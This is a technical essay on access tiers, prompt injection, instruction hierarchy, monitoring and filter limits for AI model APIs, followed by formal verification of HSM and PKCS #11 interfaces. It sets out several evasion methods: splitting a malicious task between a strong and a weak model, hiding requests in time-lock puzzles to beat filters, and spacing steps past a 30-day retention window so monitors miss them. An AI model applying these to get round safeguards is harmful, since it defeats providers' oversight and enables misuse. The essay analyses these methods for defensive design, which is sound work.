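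An address allowlist doesn't stop an approved customer from passing on other people's requests. OpenAI forbids resale, proxying and any use by third parties, but a request that an employee forwards for a friend still comes from an approved address with a valid key. The service can verify which project sent the request but has no direct way to verify who the answer is for.

The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose a software company has Daybreak approval for its security team and builds a public help chatbot in the same project. If the chatbot's requests run with Daybreak enabled, a stranger who uses it gets answers under the security team's privileges, which makes the chatbot a confused deputy. OpenAI's contract terms prohibit this, and its setup instructions tell companies to keep Daybreak in separate projects for internal use. The separate project and the off-by-default switch make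 the mistake less likely in practice.

Access boundaries can also fail on partner platforms. Amazon sells the Daybreak models on its cloud under their own names, so a customer there chooses the tier by choosing the model. The customer's Amazon permissions must then prevent other programs from using that model. A provider needs every partner that hosts its models to enforce the same tiers, just as OpenAI had to extend its protections for hidden reasoning to partner-hosted copies.

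In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model and the predecessor of Mythos 5. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic did not confirm how the group got in or what it did. If Bloomberg's account is right, the group needed no jailbreak, because the model already had fewer restrictions.

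### Privilege inside a prompt

Developers also divide powers within a single conversation. A shop's chatbot might receive instructions from the AI provider, the shop, a customer and a web page that the customer asks about. These sources shouldn't have equal authority. The customer may choose which product to discuss but may not grant himself a refund, and the chatbot shouldn't follow any instructions on the web page.

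The early GPT-4 interfaces enforced this badly. In 2023, Pelrine and colleagues found that GPT-4 assistants could be made to execute arbitrary function calls, and that they readily disclosed which functions a developer had connected to them and the format of each call. The assistants also followed instructions that the researchers had put inside a document, when they retrieved it to answer a question.

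*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposes ranking system instructions first, then the user's, and then text from tools and web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher ones. Later versions rank the developer's instructions between the provider's and the user's.

To teach this, Wallace and colleagues generated two types of training example. In the first, the lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher-ranked one, as when a user asks an email assistant to write in Spanish, and the model learns to comply. In the second, the two conflict, as when an email tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model learns to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. A version of GPT-3.5 trained this way resisted attacks much better, including some types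 absent from its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

Current models follow the ranking of instructions far more reliably. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Astra resisted 99.99 percent of attempts by users to override higher-ranked instructions. It also resisted 99.79 percent of instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, collaborated on a harder test using 1,810 selected attacks. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27 percent for Sol.

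The number of attempts matters because an attacker can automate them. If each hidden instruction had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 would work is

$$1 - 0.9979^{1000} \approx 0.88$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that resists one attack will probably resist close copies of it. Still, a language model follows its ranking of instructions only with high probability, whereas a hardware security module (HSM) that checks a key's role gets the same result every time. The model receives all instructions as one sequence of tokens, and only its training makes it treat the developer's tokens differently from a stranger's.

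A written rule also doesn't remove a model's ability to break it. OpenAI gave Astra a policy on when to ask the user for approval, then tested it in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 percent of the relevant tests. Those tests were designed to provoke mistakes, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

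The stronger fix is to check permissions outside the model. When the shop's chatbot asks for a refund, the program that issues refunds can check the permissions of the customer in the conversation instead of the chatbot's. A successful prompt injection could then do only what that customer was already allowed to do. This works well for actions, which a program can refuse to carry out, but less well for knowledge, which the model can disclose in an ordinary reply.

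### When permitted requests add up

Every check described so far applies to a single caller or request. The composition problem arises when each request is acceptable but the answers together give the customer something the provider forbids. OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, so OpenAI assesses cyber risk for a whole operation or campaign.

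Statisticians met the same problem in databases decades earlier. A census office wants to publish totals and averages without revealing anyone's details, and research on how to do this became known as inference control. Suppose that a firm with 12 employees keeps their salaries in a database. To protect individuals, the database gives totals only for groups of three to nine people. An analyst asks two questions:

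| Question | People in the group | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| What do all the women earn? | 6 | £252,000 |
| What do the women who aren't lawyers earn? | 5 | £190,000 |

Both groups are within the limits, but they differ only by the firm's one woman lawyer, so the difference between their totals, £62,000, is her salary. No rule about the size of a single group can prevent this, because the leak comes from how the two groups overlap.

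The database could refuse the second question because its group overlaps too much with the first. It would then have to keep a record of every analyst's questions, and two colleagues could still ask one question each and combine the answers. The overlap rule would also block an honest analyst who wanted both totals for a report on pay.

Another remedy is to add random noise to each answer. If the typical error in each answer is £5,000, the typical error in the difference between the two answers is about £7,100, which hides the lawyer's salary fairly well. But if the database adds fresh noise each time, the analyst can ask both questions 100 times and average the results, which reduces the error to about £710. The database therefore also has to limit the total number of answers it gives.

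Differential privacy, a method that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes this limit precise. Let *D* and *D′* be two databases that differ in one person's record. A mechanism *M* for answering questions satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible answers *S*,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A small *ε* means the answers would have been almost as likely without that person's true record. The values of *ε* add up across questions. One answer with *ε* = 0.1 can change the odds of any guess about a person by a factor of at most 1.11, and 20 such answers by a factor of at most 7.4. The operator sets a total budget for *ε*, and the database stops answering when the budget is used up.

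Language models are harder to protect in this way because the provider has no list of every dangerous fact, and an attacker can combine the model's answers with textbooks, search engines and other models. A database operator, by contrast, knows which entry is secret and can calculate how much a total reveals about it.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), by David Glukhov and colleagues, distinguishes an attacker who forces a model to state a forbidden answer, as in a jailbreak, from an inferential adversary, who works the answer out from permitted replies. The inferential adversary breaks a forbidden question into smaller ones that honest people also ask, then combines the model's answers. In the paper's tests, this method extracted dangerous knowledge from a model with safeguards more effectively than ordinary jailbreaks did.

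They measure the damage by how far the replies shift the adversary's beliefs about the forbidden answer. Suppose that a question has four equally likely answers, so the adversary starts with a 25 percent chance of guessing right. One harmless-looking reply rules out two of them. Another makes one of the remaining answers 90 percent likely. The adversary has gained

$$\log_2 \frac{0.90}{0.25} \approx 1.85 \text{ bits}$$

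about the answer, although the model never stated it. A filter that looks for the forbidden answer in each reply would find nothing.

Glukhov and colleagues argue that a provider should put an upper bound on this leakage, much as differential privacy bounds what a database reveals. They also prove that any such bound makes the model less useful. If an honest student can learn something relevant to a dangerous question from a reply, an adversary can learn it too, so limiting what the adversary learns also limits what the student learns. The framework makes this trade-off clear, but applying it would require an estimate of what each attacker already knows, which nobody has for a real customer.

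Attackers can also send the permitted requests to different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied attackers who split a task, giving the hard but harmless steps to a strong model with good safeguards and the easy but malicious steps to a weaker model with poor safeguards.

A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose that a task has one hard step and one malicious step, and that the models complete them at these rates:

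| Who does the work | Hard step | Malicious step | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Weak model alone | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Strong model for the hard step, weak model for the malicious one | 90% | 80% | 72% |

Each model would pass a safety test that used the whole task. Jones and colleagues found this pattern when they tried to produce vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets. Combinations of two models succeeded much more often than either model alone. They conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to misuse without producing a malicious output.

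This weakens the case for testing a model in isolation, which is how providers mostly decide what each tier may do. If the malicious step runs on an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer, the provider of the strong model also has a record of only the harmless steps. The attack fails when the hard step is also the malicious one, as in finding and exploiting a new flaw in a well-defended system, because the weak model can't do that step.

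### Limits, monitoring and identity checks

A provider can limit what each user obtains over time, and some of OpenAI's rules already depend on quantity. For users outside its trusted access programme, its monitors block large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of exploits that chain several flaws. Accounts that show a pattern of escalation may be monitored more closely, held to stricter refusal rules, invited to apply for trusted access or banned.

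These limits lack the clear unit that a database budget has. A provider can count requests or tokens, but ten requests may contribute more to an attack than ten thousand. Tight limits also have the greatest effect on the most active customers, including professional security teams. And per-account limits work only if the provider knows which accounts belong to the same person.

Monitoring across requests is more flexible because it can look for patterns instead of volume, but it requires the provider to keep the requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began retaining all business customers' prompts and outputs for these models for 30 days, even for customers who had previously paid for zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one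 will work. Each prompt looks unremarkable, so the attack is obvious only when they are viewed together. Espionage and extortion campaigns also tend to show up only across many requests.

To limit the intrusion, Anthropic does not let its staff read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one when, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

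A patient attacker could try to outlast this window, for example by spacing 12 steps 31 days apart. No two steps would then be stored at the same time unless an earlier one had been flagged. The plan would take 341 days, so the window would at least slow the attack. Conversations through Amazon's or Google's cloud stay with those companies, so spreading an operation across platforms could also make it harder to see as a whole.

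Privacy problems with the 30-day retention rule prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models and led Microsoft to restrict its own staff's use, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Less than three months after introducing the rule, Anthropic announced a replacement that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the rollout was due to begin in the autumn and that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until then. Anthropic had worked on the system with more than 100 customers, and OpenAI described similar technology at about the same time, according to The Stack.

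Customer-held storage suits a bank that wants to keep its data private. It is a weaker defence when the customer is the attacker, who might delete or alter the records. The provider would need to detect missing data and then cut off that customer's access. Comparing activity across customers may also be harder when each one holds its own records.

Some interfaces make it technically difficult to link requests. OpenAI uses a separate monitor to detect when Astra itself acts outside a user's instructions. The monitor can examine stateless requests, which carry no lasting conversation identifier, but it cannot join them into a complete record of what an agent did or pause the conversation automatically. Statelessness, which some customers value for privacy, makes this kind of monitoring hard.

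Identity checks make limits and monitoring more effective because they tie accounts to people and make bans somewhat harder to evade. Their main drawback is that they exclude some people. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue if they are at least 18, but Daybreak Red is open only to approved businesses, with a few exceptions. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval, and OpenAI also restricts access in places it considers high risk. An independent researcher who finds flaws in widely used software may have a strong case for access to Astra's full abilities but no company through which to apply. Applicants also have to give OpenAI information about themselves and their work that ordinary customers can keep private.

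Honest users in the lowest tier are sometimes flagged by mistake. Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that it deliberately set them to catch some harmless requests. On a service with a million sessions a day, customers could get at least one answer from a weaker model in up to 50,000 sessions. OpenAI warns that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

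### A theorem about filters

Better classifiers should reduce these errors, but filters have a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Sarah Ball and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that run outside a language model and try to block harmful prompts before the model reads them. It proves that, for some models, an attacker can easily write prompts that produce harmful output and that no efficient filter of this kind can distinguish from harmless ones.

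The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take a known amount of computing time to solve, and using more processors doesn't speed them up much. Suppose a filter has one second to check each prompt and the model has a minute to answer. The attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve and disguises the puzzle as ordinary text. The filter runs out of time before it can find the request, but the model solves the puzzle, reads the request and answers it.

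The result depends on these assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles must exist. Cryptographers have plausible candidates but no proof that the puzzles are as hard as they appear.
- The filter must have less computing power than the model. A filter with as much time as the model could solve the puzzle too.
- The filter must be outside the model, without use of its weights or internal activity.
- The model must be able and willing to solve the puzzle and act on what it finds. The theorem establishes that such models exist, and leaves open whether any commercial model is one of them.

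Ball and colleagues also identify a setting in which filtering the model's output is computationally intractable, again under cryptographic assumptions. They conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe in general, and that the defence has to include the model's own judgement.

The assumption about computing power matches how providers build their systems. OpenAI runs a fast classifier on every conversation and sends only suspicious content to a slower reasoning model, which would be expensive to run on everything. A disguised prompt that gets past the classifier may never reach the reasoning model, although the system also checks what the model writes in response.

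The theorem only partly applies to OpenAI's activation classifiers. Like the probes that Youstra and colleagues tested on coded requests, these classifiers read the model's internal activity, so they can use the work the model does to solve a puzzle. This removes the disadvantage that the proof relies on, although the harmful meaning may still not appear in a form the classifiers recognise.

Neither kind of classifier solves the composition problem. The theorem concerns a harmful request hidden in a single prompt. When an attacker splits a task into harmless steps, even a filter with unlimited computing power could classify each one correctly and still block none of them.

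## How formal methods check a security API

To rule out every attack made of permitted requests, a designer has to consider every sequence of those requests. A device with 60 commands allows about 778 million sequences of five commands, not counting the different inputs an attacker could choose. Nobody can test them all, so researchers describe the interface mathematically and have a program search the description for attacks or prove that there are none.

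### Messages as terms and commands as rules

Most of this work uses the symbolic model, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao developed for communication protocols in the early 1980s. It represents a message as a term, an expression built from names and function symbols, rather than as bits. The name *k* might stand for a key, senc(*m*, *k*) for the message *m* encrypted under *k*, and h(*n*, *k*) for a handle to *k*. The label *n* distinguishes handles to the same key.

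The model assumes perfect encryption, so the attacker needs *k* to get *m* out of senc(*m*, *k*). Two rules describe what an attacker can do on their own computer:

$$x,\ y \;\to\; \mathrm{senc}(x, y) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{senc}(x, y),\ y \;\to\; x$$

Anyone who has the terms on the left can derive the term on the right. Suppose an attacker has senc(*a*, *b*), senc(*b*, *c*) and *c*. Applying the second rule gives *b*, and applying it again gives *a*. The attacker's knowledge is the closure of the starting terms, meaning everything that any number of such steps can produce. Without *c*, the closure contains neither *a* nor *b*.

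The device's commands are also rules. Delaune, Kremer and Steel, in *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11*, added conditions on the attributes of each handle. In their model, the rules for wrapping and decrypting are essentially these:

$$\text{Wrap:}\quad h(n_1, k_1),\ h(n_2, k_2);\ \ \mathrm{extract}(n_1),\ \mathrm{wrap}(n_2) \;\to\; \mathrm{senc}(k_1, k_2)$$

$$\text{Decrypt:}\quad h(n_2, k_2),\ \mathrm{senc}(x, k_2);\ \ \mathrm{decrypt}(n_2) \;\to\; x$$

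Under the first rule, an attacker with handles to an exportable key and a key that may wrap others learns the exportable key encrypted under the wrapping key. Other rules generate keys, import them, and switch attributes on and off.

The security requirement is that the attacker never has both a handle marked "sensitive" and the key it refers to. A device is secure in the model if no sequence of rules leads to a state where this happens. A model checker, a program that explores the reachable states of a system, can look for one. Here it finds the wrap-and-decrypt attack in three steps:

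| Step | Rule | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | The attacker has handles to *k*<sub>1</sub>, which is sensitive but exportable, and to *k*<sub>2</sub>, which may decrypt |
| 1 | Switch on the wrap attribute | *k*<sub>2</sub> may now wrap as well as decrypt |
| 2 | Wrap | The attacker learns senc(*k*<sub>1</sub>, *k*<sub>2</sub>) |
| 3 | Decrypt | The attacker learns *k*<sub>1</sub> |

Tools built for communication protocols usually do poorly on security APIs, according to Steel. A protocol typically has about six messages in a fixed order, while an API may have dozens of commands that a caller can use in any order. Attributes in an API can also change, but some earlier models treated every fact as permanent, so a tool could combine two steps that no real device would allow together and report a false attack.

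### Ten experiments on PKCS #11

Delaune and colleagues modelled the central key-management commands of PKCS #11, whose specification ran to 392 pages. They used a model checker called NuSMV to look for an attack, added a restriction to block it, and searched again. The first seven of their ten experiments went as follows:

| Restrictions | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Only those in the standard | Wrap-and-decrypt attack | 4.5 s |
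| No key may both wrap and decrypt | The attacker encrypts a known key as data, imports it and uses it to wrap the target | 7.6 s |
| Also, no key may both encrypt and unwrap | The attacker re-imports a wrapping key and lets the second copy decrypt | 1.9 s |
| Also, no key may both wrap and unwrap | No attack found | 1 min 1 s |
| The same, with public-key encryption added | The attacker encrypts a known key under a public key, imports it and wraps the target with it | 10 min 30 s |
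| Also, the target may be wrapped only under a trusted key | The attacker steals the trusted key, then the target | 3 min 28 s |
| Also, the trusted key may be wrapped only under trusted keys | No attack found | 1 min 21 s |

The attack in the second row was previously unknown, and it worked even though the researchers had applied Clulow's suggested repair for wrap-and-decrypt. They had also made the attributes permanent once set, but the attack got around this by using a second key. The tool found the attack in less than eight seconds, though a designer reasoning by hand could easily miss it.

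### Why the tools need bounds or abstractions

Whether an attacker can learn a secret through an API is an undecidable problem, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every set of API rules. The proofs that Delaune and colleagues cite rely on Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about tiles with one string of letters on top and another below. The goal is to line up tiles, using each as many times as needed, so that the top and bottom read the same. For example, a tile with "a" over "ab", followed by one with "bb" over "b", gives "abb" on both lines. No algorithm can determine for every set of tiles whether a solution exists. But any set of tiles can be translated into API rules under which the attacker learns a secret exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that worked for every API would therefore also work for every tile puzzle, so no such program can exist.

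Researchers can still settle the question for a particular API. This is difficult because an attacker can build ever larger terms and keep creating new keys and handles, and either can make the search infinite.

Delaune and colleagues dealt with large terms by giving each position in a term an expected kind, such as a key or a label. They proved that if their rules allow an attack, the rules also allow one in which every position holds the expected kind. A search for attacks can therefore ignore terms such as encryptions of encryptions. But the problem remains undecidable if the number of new keys is unlimited, so they also fixed the number of keys and handles.

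These two limits make the search finite. With three symmetric keys and two handles for each, the attacker can possess at most three keys, nine encryptions of one key under another, and six handles. Whether the attacker has each of these is a yes-or-no fact, which gives 18 facts. Six attributes on each of the six handles add 36 more, for a total of 54. There are therefore up to 2<sup>54</sup> states, but a model checker can represent many states at once. The largest models in the experiments had 128 such facts, and models with more handles often needed more than the computer's four gigabytes of memory.

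The drawback is that "no attack found" applies only within the bound. An attack that needs one more key than the model contains would go unnoticed. Other methods avoid this limit but have their own drawbacks:

| Method | How it handles unlimited keys | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking with a bound | It considers only a fixed number | It can miss an attack that needs more |
| ProVerif, a protocol verifier | It uses an abstraction that can represent an unlimited number of keys | It can report attacks that would not work |
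| Tamarin, another verifier | It reasons about all of them without a bound | It may never finish, or may need help from a person |
| Type systems | They check the code of each command against general rules | They can reject a secure design without producing an attack |

### Testing the model on real devices

In 2010, Matteo Bortolozzo and colleagues in Venice and France presented Tookan, a tool that models a device from its actual behavior, which may differ from its specification. Tookan sends commands to a token, works out which functions the token supports and how it restricts them, and writes a model for a model checker. If the checker finds an attack, Tookan runs it on the token.

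The 2010 paper reported attacks on nine of 17 commercial tokens, according to the project page of secgroup, a research group at Ca' Foscari University in Venice. A talk by Steel (2011), *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, updated the count to ten of 18. Every device that let users wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable.

Many of the failures were simpler than wrap-and-decrypt. On six of the ten devices, the first attack Tookan found was to ask for a sensitive key, which the token returned unencrypted. Another token did the same with keys marked unextractable. The standard forbids both behaviors, so a model based only on the specification would have missed them.

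Biehl and Künnemann (2024), in *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security APIs*, extended this approach beyond PKCS #11. An attack often depends on which keys an organisation has stored and what each may be used for, so a demonstration written for one organisation often fails at another. They wrote the API as rules for ProVerif and attached code to each rule that represents an action by the attacker. When ProVerif finds an attack, it produces a tree that shows which steps depend on which. Their system fills in the code for each step and puts the steps in a workable order to produce a program that carries out the attack.

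The method was tried on PKCS #11, the Web Cryptography API in browsers, and the YubiHSM2, a commercial HSM that nobody had formally modelled before. The generated programs worked in every experiment. Finding an attack usually took seconds and never more than five minutes.

A working program shows that the attack succeeds on the device as well as in the model, and it can convince a manager who would not follow a formal proof. If the program fails, the model or the tool's abstraction is inaccurate. The researchers acknowledge that criminals could also adapt the generated programs.

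### Proving a cloud HSM configuration secure

Cloud companies now rent out HSMs that customers operate remotely. These devices need to support the standard PKCS #11 commands so that existing programs work, which rules out many repairs researchers have proposed. In *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, Focardi and Luccio (2021) kept the full set of commands by dividing powers among users.

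Their configuration has three roles. Normal users run the everyday applications, which an attacker is most likely to compromise. Key managers create the keys that wrap other keys, and a security officer marks those wrapping keys as trusted. These users follow five rules:

1. Every sensitive key is either impossible to export or exportable only under a trusted key.
2. The security officer marks a key as trusted only if a key manager created it for that purpose.
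3. A trusted key may wrap and unwrap, but never encrypt or decrypt data. This prevents wrap-and-decrypt.
4. Nobody can export a trusted key, so an attacker cannot re-import it in a second role.
5. The device generates each trusted key itself, so an attacker cannot supply one whose value they know.

In their sixth experiment, Delaune and colleagues had found an attack on trusted keys that began with the attacker exporting the trusted key. The fourth rule prevents this export.

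Focardi and Luccio used Tamarin to prove that an attacker who controls normal users can never learn a key protected by these rules. The proof covers any number of users, keys and sessions, and took about 90 seconds on a 2018 laptop. To simplify it, they gave the attacker some powers that a real one would first have to gain, such as direct use of every key that may encrypt or decrypt data, so the result also holds for weaker attackers. They also had Tamarin confirm that every action in the model can happen, because the proof would also succeed on a model whose commands could never run.

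The proof assumes that the key managers and the security officer follow the rules and that the attacker controls none of them. It also assumes that only the user who created a key can change its attributes, which PKCS #11 doesn't require but Amazon's CloudHSM already enforced. The proof covers only symmetric encryption and a core set of commands. The main practical drawback is that nobody can export a trusted key through PKCS #11, so an organisation cannot protect its wrapping keys with other wrapping keys.

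An organisation that cannot change its configuration can monitor the commands instead. In *Run-time Attack Detection in Cryptographic APIs*, Focardi and Squarcina simplified the model of Delaune and colleagues and proved that every leak of a sensitive key involves a device wrapping the key under an insecure one, decrypting data that contains the key, or both. A monitor needs to watch only for these two events, even when an attacker spreads the commands over several devices. It also needs a fingerprint of each sensitive key, which identifies the key without revealing it. Focardi and Squarcina proved that a monitor without fingerprints must miss some attacks.

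### Measuring partial leaks

The symbolic model treats a secret as either known or unknown. An attacker who has narrowed a PIN down to two candidates still counts as not knowing it, so a proof of secrecy could hold until the last query. Other methods deal with this by examining how the device's answers depend on the secret.

The strictest requirement is non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It says that secret inputs must have no effect on what an observer sees. If *f*(*s*, *x*) is the device's answer when the secret is *s* and the caller's input is *x*, then for any two secrets *s* and *s′* and every input *x*,

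$$f(s, x) = f(s', x)$$

No useful PIN check can satisfy this, so the designer must let the check release some information and make sure an attacker cannot use it to learn more than intended.

A type system can check such a rule by examining the code without running it. *Type-Based Analysis of Generic Key Management APIs*, by Adão, Focardi and Luccio, gives each value one level for confidentiality and another for integrity. An attacker should not be able to read a value with high confidentiality or alter one with high integrity. The type checker rejects a command that treats a low-integrity value as if it had high integrity. The paper uses this method to protect keys, but the same idea applies to PINs.

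In 2009, Matteo Centenaro and colleagues developed a type system for PIN-processing interfaces. It enforces robustness, meaning an attacker cannot change what the device reveals by tampering with its inputs. The attack with chosen decimalisation tables violates robustness because the caller's table determines what a "yes" reveals about the PIN. Authenticating the table gives it high integrity, so the caller can no longer use it to change what the device reveals.

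Robustness limits who can choose the question but not how much the answers reveal. Quantitative information flow measures that amount in bits. One common measure, min-entropy leakage, which Geoffrey Smith proposed in 2009, starts from the attacker's chance of guessing the secret *S* in one try. Before seeing any output, the best choice is the most likely secret:

$$V(S) = \max_s P(s)$$

After seeing an output *o*, the attacker chooses the secret that is most likely given that output. The average chance of success over all outputs is

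$$V(S \mid O) = \sum_o \max_s P(s)\,P(o \mid s)$$

The leakage is the logarithm of the improvement:

$$L = \log_2 \frac{V(S \mid O)}{V(S)}$$

Take an ordinary check of one trial PIN, when all 10,000 PINs are equally likely. The attacker starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance. With probability 1/10,000 the device says yes, and the attacker knows the PIN. Otherwise 9,999 candidates remain, and the attacker picks one of them. The average chance of success is now

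$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1 + \frac{9{,}999}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{9{,}999} = \frac{2}{10{,}000}$$

The chance has doubled, so the query leaks log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

The first query in Bond and Zieliński's sample run, which used a chosen table to separate 4,096 PINs from the other 5,904, also leaks exactly one bit by this measure. Each group adds 1/10,000 to the chance of success, whatever its size. Yet on average this query gives hundreds of times as much information as the ordinary guess. Min-entropy leakage doesn't reflect the difference because it depends only on the chance that the next guess is right, and both queries raise that chance equally.

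The difference appears once the attacker can make several queries. When the secrets are equally likely and the device's answers involve no randomness, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Ordinary guessing has few outcomes, because the attacker stops at the first yes and every other answer is no. If each query instead split every remaining group roughly in half, the number of outcomes would double each time:

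| Queries | Leakage from ordinary guesses | Chance of then naming the PIN | Leakage from even splits | Chance of then naming the PIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.02% | 1 bit | 0.02% |
| 3 | 2 bits | 0.04% | 3 bits | 0.08% |
| 10 | 3.5 bits | 0.11% | 10 bits | 10.24% |
| 14 | 3.9 bits | 0.15% | 13.3 bits | 100% |

A designer who measured only one query would therefore find no reason to prefer the safer interface. The measurement has to cover every sequence of queries the device allows before it locks the account.

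The even splits are an ideal, because the tables and offsets limit the questions an attacker can ask. Real attacks still come close. *Security APIs* (secgroup, 2024) reports that automatically generated strategies need an average of 14.47 calls for a four-digit PIN and 19.3 for a five-digit one. Steel describes another way to search for such strategies, which models the device and the attacker as a Markov decision process, where the attacker chooses each action and the result has a known probability. A tool can then look for the choices most likely to reveal the PIN.

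### Where a proof stops

A proof establishes that a model satisfies a stated rule, so an inaccurate model can make an insecure device look safe. This happened in the fourth experiment by Delaune and colleagues, which found no attack. In their model, the device can decrypt only data that someone has encrypted, but a real device may decrypt any string of the right length and return the result. Delaune and colleagues note that adding this behaviour to the model would reveal an attack on the same configuration.

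For example, suppose a key may both decrypt data and unwrap other keys, as the configuration allowed. The attacker asks the device to decrypt a random string, receives *d*, and then submits the same string as a wrapped key. The device performs the same calculation and stores *d* as a new key, whose value the attacker knows. The attacker can now give this key permission to wrap other keys and use it to export the target key.

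Some attacks depend on details deliberately left out of the symbolic model. Two of Clulow's attacks on PKCS #11 exploited particular encryption algorithms, and Delaune and colleagues excluded both because they model encryption as perfect. The model also does not represent time or electrical power, so it cannot show that a device leaks a key through its response time or power use.

Stanley-Oakes addressed some of these gaps with a computational model, which replaces the assumption of perfect encryption with precise assumptions about real encryption schemes. To represent leaks through side channels, the model also lets the attacker obtain some keys outright, choosing each one based on what it has seen so far. The proof shows that such leaks don't endanger data protected by unrelated keys. Finding out whether a particular device leaks still requires testing the hardware.

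A proof also covers only the properties someone specified. Delaune and colleagues checked that sensitive keys stay secret. *Formal Analysis of Key Integrity in PKCS#11* (Falcone and Focardi, 2010) extended the model to attackers who overwrite stored keys. Such an attacker could replace an honest user's key with a known one and read whatever the user then encrypts with it, without learning the original key.

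An attacker can misuse a key without stealing it. Focardi and Luccio give the example of a certification authority, which uses a secret key to sign the certificates that identify websites. An attacker who controls the authority's application can have the HSM sign false certificates. The key never leaves the HSM, so the attack doesn't break the rule Focardi and Luccio proved. The authority can revoke the false certificates once it finds them, whereas a stolen key would force it to revoke every certificate it had signed.

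## Can formal methods model an AI model's interface?

A model-access API has the same basic arrangement as an HSM: an untrusted customer sends commands to a server that holds secrets. Whether the same tools can check it depends on four premises:

1. The provider can state exactly which rule the interface must keep.
2. Every command has a known effect.
3. Someone can put a limit on what an attacker learns from the outputs.
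4. The deployed service behaves like the model that the tool checked.

PKCS #11 devices meet these premises well enough for proofs to be useful, but an AI interface meets them only for some attacks.

### Testing the premises

A security rule can sound more exact than it is. The PKCS #11 usage guide states that "a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive". Focardi and Luccio point out that this is true of the key's attribute, which nobody can switch off, but an attacker can still learn the key itself through wrap-and-decrypt. The tools check a rule about the key's value instead. An AI provider's rules can be equally precise when they protect particular strings, such as a reasoning trace or another customer's files. The rule "no customer obtains a dangerous ability" is less precise because it doesn't specify what the attacker must not have.

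Much of a model-access API is ordinary software with known effects. It checks accounts, decrypts blocks and selects the model for each request. The server's calculation for generating text is exact, but nobody can predict, for every possible prompt, whether the reply will contain a secret.

A formal model can avoid this problem by assuming that a reply may depend on everything the language model read. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. When a language model reads several items, its reply gets a label at least as restrictive as any of theirs. If the model reads one secret email and a hundred public web pages, its reply counts as secret, even if the model ignored the email.

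A limit on what the outputs reveal is easy to state but hard to make useful. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits. A reply of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16,600 bits. If the weights could not be compressed, recovering them all from the text would take at least about 6.7 million such replies. Adding 20 log probabilities of 16 bits each to every token would raise the limit per reply at least twentyfold. But a rival doesn't need all the weights to build a good copy, so the calculation is little help in deciding how many replies are safe to sell.

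An attack found in a formal model also has to work on the real service. Biehl and Künnemann suggest that when a generated attack program fails, researchers can use the failure to correct the formal model. That is harder when the service runs a language model, because a failure could mean that the server rejected the request or only that the language model refused this time. Green and Panfilov's team got different results when they moved blocks between Claude models, which could likewise reflect a change in Anthropic's service or a gap in the earlier tests. The provider can read its own server code, so it can check much better than outsiders whether the formal model matches the service.

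The first three premises depend on the attack:

| Attack | Is the rule exact? | Are the effects known? | Is there a useful limit on what leaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving encrypted reasoning between models | Yes | Yes, except for the model's reply | Only by assuming that the reply can reveal everything |
| Recovering the last layer from logits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distillation | Only if it forbids what customers pay for | Yes | No |
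| Removing refusals by fine-tuning | Only as a score on a test | No | No |
| Assembling harm from permitted requests | No | Yes, for each request | Only with an estimate of what the attacker already knows |

### Encrypted reasoning as a set of rules

The following model of encrypted reasoning is an illustration and much simpler than a real service. It borrows the style of Biehl and Künnemann's rules for the YubiHSM2. Three kinds of fact describe the attacker's position:

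- knows(*x*) means that the attacker knows *x*.
- owns(*u*) means that the attacker controls account *u*.
- context(*u*, *c*, *m*, *x*) means that model *m* can read *x* in session *c* of account *u*.

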